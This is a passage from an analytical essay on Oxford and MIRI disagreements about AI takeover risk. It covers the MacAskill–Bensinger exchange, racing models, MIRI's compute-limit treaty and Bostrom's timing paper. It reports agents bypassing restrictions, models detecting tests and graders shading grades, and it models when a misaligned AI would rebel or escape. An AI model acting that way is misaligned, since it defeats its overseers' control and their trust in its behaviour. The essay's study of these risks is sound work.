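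MIRI replies that the book's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Bensinger (2025), in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the AI in the takeover story gets stuck at about human level. He thinks AIs probably will speed up AI research, but that everyone could die even if they don't. He compares approaching superintelligence gradually to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

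Some readers in the Bay Area weren't convinced. Clara Collier, a self-described rationalist who worries about superintelligence, reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*. She argued that people get only one attempt at alignment if AI improves very suddenly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the assumption that it will. Max Harms of MIRI objected in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that a runaway explosion isn't a key part of MIRI's case. In the comments, Collier conceded that she had put the point too strongly, but still thought the scenario made no sense unless the first dangerous AI was radically different from earlier ones.

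Bensinger's best answer is the story of a ruler who says his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but at some point a coup becomes possible, and the general's loyalty up to then is poor evidence of what he'll do next. The story shows that the testing gap can exist without any jump in ability, but not that the gap is nearly always fatal. A ruler who can watch the general closely, compare him with other generals and read some of his letters has more evidence than the general's past behaviour. If the army grows more slowly, the ruler has more time to gather that evidence.

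### MacAskill's review

In his review, posted on X in September 2025, MacAskill praised Yudkowsky and Soares for stating their beliefs plainly but thought their arguments were worse than he had expected.

He first criticised the comparison with evolution. Developers are trying to make AIs that behave well in new situations, whereas natural selection wasn't aimed at producing creatures that would keep maximising their number of descendants in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can observe an AI in many situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour, partly look inside it, and shape it in much finer detail than natural selection can. They can also train it not to want power, a desire that evolution strongly rewarded. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did much to popularise the idea that AI would advance gradually, had earlier suggested animal breeding as a better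 comparison. He expected that carefully breeding humans to be friendly and accept correction would work until their abilities were well beyond those of humans today, though it would eventually break down.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly anticipated this. They write that if every complication showed up early and had an easy fix, they would claim only that everyone dies if a fool builds superintelligence. They expect some complications to appear only after an AI has thought about its own goals or built new AIs, when it may be too late for developers to respond. Bensinger adds that current fixes are often shallow, such as safeguards that fail when the user switches to Portuguese. But this is a prediction about how well the tools will work, and listing hidden dangers doesn't show that every tool will miss them.

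MacAskill also thought the book skipped the most important period, between AIs of roughly human ability and a strong superintelligence. He would break the question of whether humans can align a superintelligence into steps, asking first whether they can align a slightly weaker AI, then whether they and that AI can align a better one, and so on. Small disagreements about each step can then produce a large disagreement about the total risk. If there are ten steps and each has a 99% chance of going well, the risk that at least one fails is about 10%. At 95% per step, it is about 40%.

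Bensinger expects these assistants to contribute almost nothing. He thinks an AI too weak to notice that its goals differ from ours is also too weak for the job, while a stronger one might be as stuck as the humans, make confident mistakes, or work against them. He also said that MIRI considers present research insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone could know it is insufficient, given that developers might also use control measures to buy time.

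His most distinctive argument, which he repeated in his interview with Wiblin, is that a misaligned AI need not cause a catastrophe. If it dislikes risk, as people do, it may prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Suppose an AI values control of the world at 1, a salary at 0.9 and a failed rebellion at 0. It will accept the salary unless it thinks a rebellion has more than a 90% chance of success. An AI that is indifferent to risk and values control of the world 10,000 times as much as the salary would rebel if it thought its chance of success was better than one in 10,000.

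Bensinger replies that takeover gets less risky as an AI gets stronger. Once its chance of success passes 90%, the AI in the example rebels. Staying loyal is risky too, because humans might build a bolder AI that threatens the present one. If the salary has only an 80% chance of continuing, it's worth 0.72 instead of 0.9, and the AI rebels once its chance of success passes 72%. A deal also requires the AI to trust people to pay. People, in turn, have to trust the AI to keep its side of the bargain once it no longer needs them, and Bensinger thinks it won't. Deals therefore look most useful with AIs of moderate ability, which are also the ones MacAskill hopes will help to align their successors.

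Finally, MacAskill objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's call to make the race to superintelligence illegal everywhere. He wrote that such a ban was very unlikely, could do harm if it stopped the leading companies and let others catch up, and distracted from more practical measures.

### What Bensinger thought MacAskill meant

Bensinger, writing mainly for himself and not for MIRI as a whole, took this last objection to mean that governments should more or less let the race continue. He supposed that MacAskill must hold a whole series of optimistic beliefs:

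- Researchers can solve alignment with the help of AIs too weak to be dangerous.
- They will have time, because no breakthrough or feedback loop will speed things up too much.
- The careful companies won't make a serious mistake, and the careless ones will be competent too, or someone will stop them without governments having to monitor computing power.
- Whoever builds superintelligence will use it wisely.

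Bensinger doubted that anyone could be more than 90% sure of all this together, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. People would keep their families off a plane if they knew it had a 10% chance of crashing, and he couldn't understand why MacAskill didn't sound more alarmed.

MacAskill replied that he held almost none of these beliefs. He expects AI to speed up AI research enormously and considers this the main challenge. His best guess is that once AI has fully automated AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance to much more progress than that. He and Thorstad disagree widely on this, although both worked at GPI. He supports monitoring computing power because it gives society more options. He also doesn't assume that people will use superintelligence wisely, and much of his recent work, including *Better Futures*,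 is about how they could waste the future even after solving alignment.

He conceded that he had worded the sentence about governance poorly, and he had some sympathy with the complaint that his tone didn't match the danger. He thought the option to slow AI development later would be extremely valuable, but he was less sure about slowing down immediately. He went back and forth on this but leaned towards thinking that slightly faster progress now would do some good, because society would recognize the problem sooner and the later acceleration might be less abrupt.

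MacAskill then described a "different perspective" from the book's, in which the risk of AI takeover is between 1% and 40% and the right response is "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. His own estimate, given on a podcast, was 1% to 10%, depending on the definition. If the book had argued for this approach, he might still have disputed its arguments, but he wouldn't have worried that readers would adopt a bad strategy. He feared that they would neglect easier improvements or give up. He had spoken to a potential donor who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety but dismissed the subject, thinking that it just meant stopping AI.

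Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, defended MacAskill's account of his own views. Shlegeris is less optimistic than MacAskill, but he said Bensinger's summary of the review had seemed like "a ridiculous straw man". He thought Bensinger had treated objections to one argument for doom as a promise that things would go well, and that people at MIRI often did this. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, who strongly disliked the review, also thought Bensinger had put too much weight on one paragraph.

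Bensinger apologised for the misunderstanding but thought it was a natural one. MacAskill had written that "the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important", which Bensinger had read as a polite way of describing a risk that might be as low as one in 10,000. He wondered whether the phrase was "the Oxford-philosopher way" of calling the situation insane.

MacAskill said that Christiano, Shlegeris, Carl Shulman and Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt broadly agreed with his strategy, though he was more optimistic than they were. All four have worked in the Bay Area. This is among the clearest evidence that the main division is between MIRI and other researchers rather than between Oxford and California, because MacAskill and Shlegeris each described the agreement themselves. But they are only a few people, and it is easier to agree that many measures would help than to agree on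 which to put first.

By the end, Bensinger thought MacAskill accepted most of what mattered to MIRI, including that the situation was crazy and that governments should get involved. Bensinger considered these points far more important than whether the risk was 20% or much higher. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to put near-certain death at the centre of their book.

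People also disagree about who has the burden of proof. MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that nothing short of a global moratorium would make a difference. One reader asked in return how he could be confident that lesser measures would be enough. This doesn't rebut MacAskill's claim, because a measure that cuts the risk from 10% to 8% is worth having even if it isn't enough. But it is a fair question for anyone who opposes a halt because they doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain. Even a 10% risk of losing everyone could justify a halt, if a halt would work. MacAskill thought someone could consistently believe that the risk is 10% and that a global moratorium is the only viable way to reduce it, but he didn't know anybody who did.

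### What happened in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had bypassed restrictions and acted on systems outside their tests. The agents were often trying to finish a task or find out how they were being scored. In some tests, newer models broke the rules less often than older ones and suspected more often that they were being tested.

| Result | Yudkowsky and Soares | MacAskill and Garfinkel |
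|---|---|---|
| Agents got round restrictions, but nobody lost control for good | Training leaves unwanted drives, and these AIs were too weak to take over | Small failures come before large ones, so people can learn from them |
| Newer models broke rules less often in some tests | Developers are patching what they can see | Developers are getting better at alignment |
| Newer models suspected tests more often | Good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence | Developers need better tests and ways to look inside models |

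The incidents fit what both sides expected. In 2020 Garfinkel predicted that AIs would fail in ways short of disaster before anyone relied on them for everything. Bensinger also expected companies to have a series of mishaps and patch each one. So the incidents are evidence against the view that such behaviour was impossible, but much weaker evidence about whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 95%.

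The falling rates of misbehaviour favour MacAskill a little, since he would expect them if repeated testing and correction works. But Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed that companies couldn't improve an AI's behaviour in tests. AIs' growing suspicion that they are being tested favours Yudkowsky and Soares more clearly. One of MacAskill's main points against the evolution analogy was that developers can observe an AI in many carefully chosen situations, and those observations are less informative if the AI can tell when it is being observed. A well-behaved AI could also recognise a test, though, so recognising one doesn't show that an AI is hiding a plan to take over.

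The evidence is also mixed on whether AIs want things, and how strange those things are. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want anything, but then describes an Anthropic experiment that counts against this criticism. Models asked to grade transcripts gave good grades about 74% of the time when a bad grade meant punishment for a transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a good grade meant punishment. A grader that cared only about quality would have given similar grades in both cases. This looks something like wanting, although the models may have been acting out a part learned from human writing. Sparing someone from punishment is also a very human motive. Collier had similarly argued that earlier misbehaviour, such as chatbots flattering their users, had perfectly understandable causes.

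Yudkowsky and Soares's story begins with an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Its makers do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful regulation of AI. Kraus thought it implausible that people would still be so careless by then. By November 2026, developers were testing their models for signs of misalignment and publishing some results, and many AI researchers wanted to slow down. Kraus was right that people would become alarmed before AI became that capable, but companies kept building more capable systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares had expected.

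MacAskill's strategy depends on AI helping with alignment before it becomes too dangerous to use. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, but their methods for aligning and monitoring models are still unreliable. Bensinger complained that people can go on saying "maybe next year" indefinitely, and asked what result would convince them that the plan wasn't working. MIRI's position is also hard to test, because evidence from an AI that is too weak to take over can't disprove a claim about a more powerful AI that could.

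## Governance, technical alignment and halting AI development

Both circles have worked on governance and technical alignment. Some of their work fits a simple division, with Oxford studying the companies and governments that build AI and the Bay Area studying the AI systems themselves. But FHI hired technical researchers six years before it had a governance programme, and MIRI, which used to describe its work as mathematics, has drafted an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

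### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early piece of Oxford governance research, presents a mathematical model of a race to build the first advanced AI. It assumes that this AI will be very powerful, so every team wants to build it first, and that a team can speed up by skimping on safety.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. The team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is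 1.

Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If both start out completely safe, each has a reason to lower its safety. Lowering it by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01, and winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01. The change also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, but this lowers its expected payoff by only 0.005. The rival reasons the same way, and both keep lowering their safety until s is 0.5. Winning is then worth half as much, because the winner's AI fails half the time, so lowering safety by another 0.01 would gain a team only 0.005, which the added risk would cancel out. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, although either team could have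 built a perfectly safe AI.

The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, all with μ at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. The surprising result is that knowledge makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes bigger risks to stay ahead. The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than recklessness. (If μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams actually help, since a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.)

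Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects would help. In their words, "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." The percentages mean little outside the model, but its assumption that any team can be completely safe if it is willing to be slow matters a great deal for the dispute with MIRI. If the most careful team could only reach a safety level of 0.1, ending the race would still leave a 90% chance of disaster. Someone who thinks developers can make AI safe by going slower will work on trust between them, while someone who thinks no developer can do so yet will want to stop them all.

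### Oxford's governance programme

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda for FHI's new programme and distinguished governance from AI safety, which is about how people build AI. He asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading company expects to reach superhuman abilities in fields like cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He argued that governance researchers should work out beforehand what advice to give that company, its rivals and their governments.

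He grouped the research into three areas: what is technically possible, how companies, governments and the public will behave, and what arrangements would be ideal. He also listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow.
- New weapons or sudden shifts in power could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or crises could escalate faster than people can manage.
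- Superhuman systems could have goals that don't match human values.
- Competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value in order to stay in the game.

Misalignment is only one of the four risks, and Dafoe thought racing would make it much more likely because safety measures take time and money. He wrote that people could radically reduce all these risks with the right institutions, and that without them it might take a technical miracle to do so.

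This is good evidence for the division-of-labour reading. Dafoe told researchers to specialise according to their strengths, and he thanked Yudkowsky and Soares, as well as Karnofsky, Amodei and Bostrom, for their help. Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* lists Open Philanthropy among the programme's funders. But he divided the work between two subjects without assigning either to a place.

Some of the programme's proposals assume that technical researchers will succeed. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant share of any profits too large to earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would go towards benefiting humanity broadly, and particularly towards reducing any harm from the AI that earned it. A company that doubts it will ever earn that much gives up far less by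 promising now than it would after the breakthrough.

Such a promise might also make a race safer. A team that expects to share in the winner's gains has less reason to mind losing, which means lower enmity in the race model. When there are two teams and neither knows its own or the other's capability, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the model's risk of disaster from 50% to zero. Real companies wouldn't follow the model this closely, and sharing profits doesn't help if the winner's AI kills everyone.

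Forethought's 2025 paper *AI-enabled coups* also addresses a risk that would remain even if alignment research succeeded, that a small group could use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson and his co-authors consider this comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself. An AI that perfectly follows its owner's wishes makes the danger worse. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that replace them could be loyal to one leader, either openly or because somebody secretly trained them to be. A few people could also have sole access to the most capable systems.

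One LessWrong reader said that a successful coup of this kind would be a sign that alignment was working, since the AI would have taken over a country and then handed it to the coup's leader. But the reader also thought that attempting a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If that's right, the political and technical problems are hard to separate. Checking a model for hidden loyalties, for example, is technical work even when it's done to protect a constitution.

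### Technical alignment at Oxford

After hiring Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012, FHI did technical research until it closed. Sandberg lists work on confining an AI that only answers questions, making learning systems safe for people to interrupt, and inferring what people value from how they behave. In 2017 Owain Evans and three colleagues published a method in which a person watches an AI learn by trial and error and blocks disastrous actions. These projects were closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's agent foundations research was.

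A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Jan Leike, another of FHI's alignment researchers, discussing AI safety there in January 2018. Garfinkel, from the governance team, is in the same room. Leike and Dafoe both helped write a 2021 article about requiring AI researchers to describe the wider effects of their work.

Evans's best-known project from this period is TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give true answers. He made it in 2021 with Stephanie Lin, also at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Its 817 questions invite common mistakes, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they were better at imitating what people write, including their misconceptions.

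In this work, an Oxford team and a colleague from a San Francisco company measured an alignment problem in existing systems. The collaboration fits the idea of a single network well, but not a division in which Oxford does policy and California does the technical work.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI moved in the opposite direction in January 2024, when a strategy update put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now has a Technical Governance Team, four of whose members wrote a detailed plan for halting AI development, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The plan would postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which might take decades.

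The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that other powerful states could join. Scher and colleagues think that halting in only one country would achieve little. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

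The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Since better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, the agreement would also restrict research that could advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Members could tighten the thresholds later.

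To check that everyone complies, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to see how people use them. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the monitoring rule quite easily, but would need a lot of time or better algorithms to train anything near the frontier.

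Inspectors would find it harder to detect banned research than to count chips, so Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restrictions. If a country refused to stop, the coalition could impose sanctions or, if necessary, disrupt its project. They accept that the plan would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk exposing secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the current race creates more. They also say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and they include a version that governments could introduce in stages.

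GovAI studied this kind of treaty before MIRI did. In 2021 it published Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan, America's failed 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control. MIRI, which had been working on theory, later formed its own governance team and reached a much more definite conclusion than GovAI about what governments should do.

### Many measures or one halt

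The difference between MacAskill's "kitchen sink" approach and MIRI's agreement has less to do with the size of the risk than people might expect. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. So someone who shares Ord's estimate instead of Yudkowsky's could still sign the agreement.

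A high p(doom) also doesn't make partial measures worthless. Suppose ten measures work independently and each removes 5% of the remaining risk. Together they cut a 10% risk to about 6% and a 95% risk to about 57%, so the absolute reduction is larger when the initial risk is higher. MIRI's researchers doubt that most such measures would remove 5% of the risk, since nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence. A licensing authority with a strict safety standard would have to refuse every applicant, which would in effect halt development.

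MacAskill's objections to a ban are mostly political. Scher and colleagues agree with him that a ban would fail if only the leading companies stopped, so they want every country to take part. He also doubts that a worldwide ban will ever happen. Scher and colleagues want a plan ready for when world leaders decide to act, and they worry that delay will make verification harder as chips spread and algorithms improve.

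The two sides could agree on much of the first stage. MacAskill and MIRI both support monitoring computing power, and a government that knows where its chips are could use that information to enforce a safety standard, a short pause or a complete halt. Their disagreement would matter in practice once someone had to decide whether to halt all development. MacAskill would first want to see how well alignment research was going, while MIRI would want the halt to be in place already.

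### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom disagrees with both of them about timing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when superintelligence should arrive on what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here counts only people who are already alive. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds, aliens and the possibility that people live in a simulation.

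About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure both. He therefore compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for someone who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks their life for nothing.

In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. The average person now alive can expect to live about 40 more years. If their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97%, since the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is then greater than 40.

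The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, it would be 33%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as it is now, it would be 67%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In the basic version, without any discount for later years of life, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

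(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07%) and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk.

Suppose an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. That makes r about 0.105, and the formula gives a threshold of about 19%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived the launch. The benefit and the loss are roughly equal, so waiting longer gains nothing.

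By then, 21% of the people alive at the start have died of ordinary causes. Life expectancy, measured from the start, is about 910 years under this plan, compared with 700 for an immediate launch and 40 for never launching. The same formula gives very different delays for other assumptions:

| Risk if launched now | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
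| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 69% |
| 95% | 10% | 15 years | 19% |

Waiting is pointless at a 50% risk if safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. Someone with a p(doom) of 95% shouldn't rush even by Bostrom's calculation. In this version, launching immediately at a 95% risk is best only if safety work removes less than about 0.06% of that risk a year.

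Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. Until someone builds an AI that can do everything people can, safety researchers have to study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. His phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" summarises the best plan in many of his scenarios, which is to build such an AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it.

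MIRI's agreement aims to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research, because Scher and colleagues fear that capabilities would then grow too quickly to control. Bostrom would stop later, after moving quickly to build the systems that MIRI most wants to prevent.

Bostrom's conclusion also differs from MacAskill's. MacAskill too leans towards slightly faster progress now, but he gives great weight to future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Ord, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper, favours a moratorium. People who worked in the same Oxford institute now hold widely different positions on whether to halt AI development.

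The paper is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's earlier work. In 2003 he considered everyone who could ever live and calculated that a year's delay would waste only about a billionth of the future. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait by that calculation is about 170 years, rather than the paper's nine, leaving aside other catastrophes in the meantime. The two answers rest on the same assumptions about AI and differ only in whose lives they count.

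### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Jan Kulveit, a former FHI researcher, objected that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to do well and the world to continue. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, a planner decides on the operation without asking what the patient wants.

Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He had already suggested that people's wishes for their families may roughly cancel out, since wanting a long life for one's children favours waiting and wanting one for one's elderly parents favours hurrying. This argument doesn't address a wish for humanity to survive.

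Another reader added a modest concern for later generations to the model by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. In the example with a 50% initial risk, this lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. I think this criticism is more useful than rejecting the model, because it shows how much the conclusion depends on giving future people no weight.

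Oliver Habryka of LessWrong was much harsher. He thought the choice of moral view had settled the answer in advance, and that Bostrom kept drifting from "if you accept this view" to unconditional statements about what humanity should do. The remark about surgery, for instance, is unconditional. Bostrom pointed out that the paper's subtitle mentions "Existing People". He also asked whether Habryka would condemn Bostrom's papers about the far future, since governments are even further from weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka answered that governments do care about extinction, even if they care less about future citizens than present ones.

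Bostrom is entitled to explore one moral view at a time, as philosophers often do. But Habryka has a point about the wording, because a reader who remembers only the surgery and harbour comparisons will take away advice that Bostrom says doesn't follow from the analysis alone.

Other readers questioned how the model scores outcomes. One noticed that Bostrom allows p(doom) to mean the expected share of people who die. A launch that killed 97% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years would then be slightly better than no launch, because the average would be 42 years per person. Another reader thought that a near miss at alignment could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI, which could be worse than death. The model doesn't include this outcome, though it is close to what worries Forethought about coups.

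Several people asked why Bostrom hadn't given more weight to other ways of living longer, such as cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) or research on ageing. He agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but he thought that few people would choose cryonics and that research on ageing had been slow.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that the disclaimers in Bostrom's paper let him disown advice that readers will naturally take from it, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the one about future generations. Häggström also thinks that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand-year life. A planner who overruled them for their own good would be acting paternalistically and risking everyone's life.

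Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom's exchanges about moral theory don't resolve this objection, because someone could accept his whole calculation and still deny that a few companies may act on it for everybody. A halt lasting decades would need public consent too, since many people would die waiting for cures. The 2025 public statement that Scher and colleagues cite calls for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" for lifting it, but doesn't specify how to measure that.

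Bostrom's paper also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, so that people refuse to pause again when it matters. It might push development into secret military projects, require a worldwide system of control that turns totalitarian, or become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might also advance suddenly when it ended. MIRI's agreement deals with the last problem by restricting research and tracking chips, but those measures need the strongest system of control. Bostrom finds a pause more attractive if a leading developer uses up its own head start on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

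A late pause could also be dangerous. Bostrom's calculations assume that the danger from misaligned AI arises at launch, which would let researchers study a finished system for months without it causing a catastrophe. If the system might escape while they study it, each month of testing adds risk, and the safest time to stop could be before anyone has built it.
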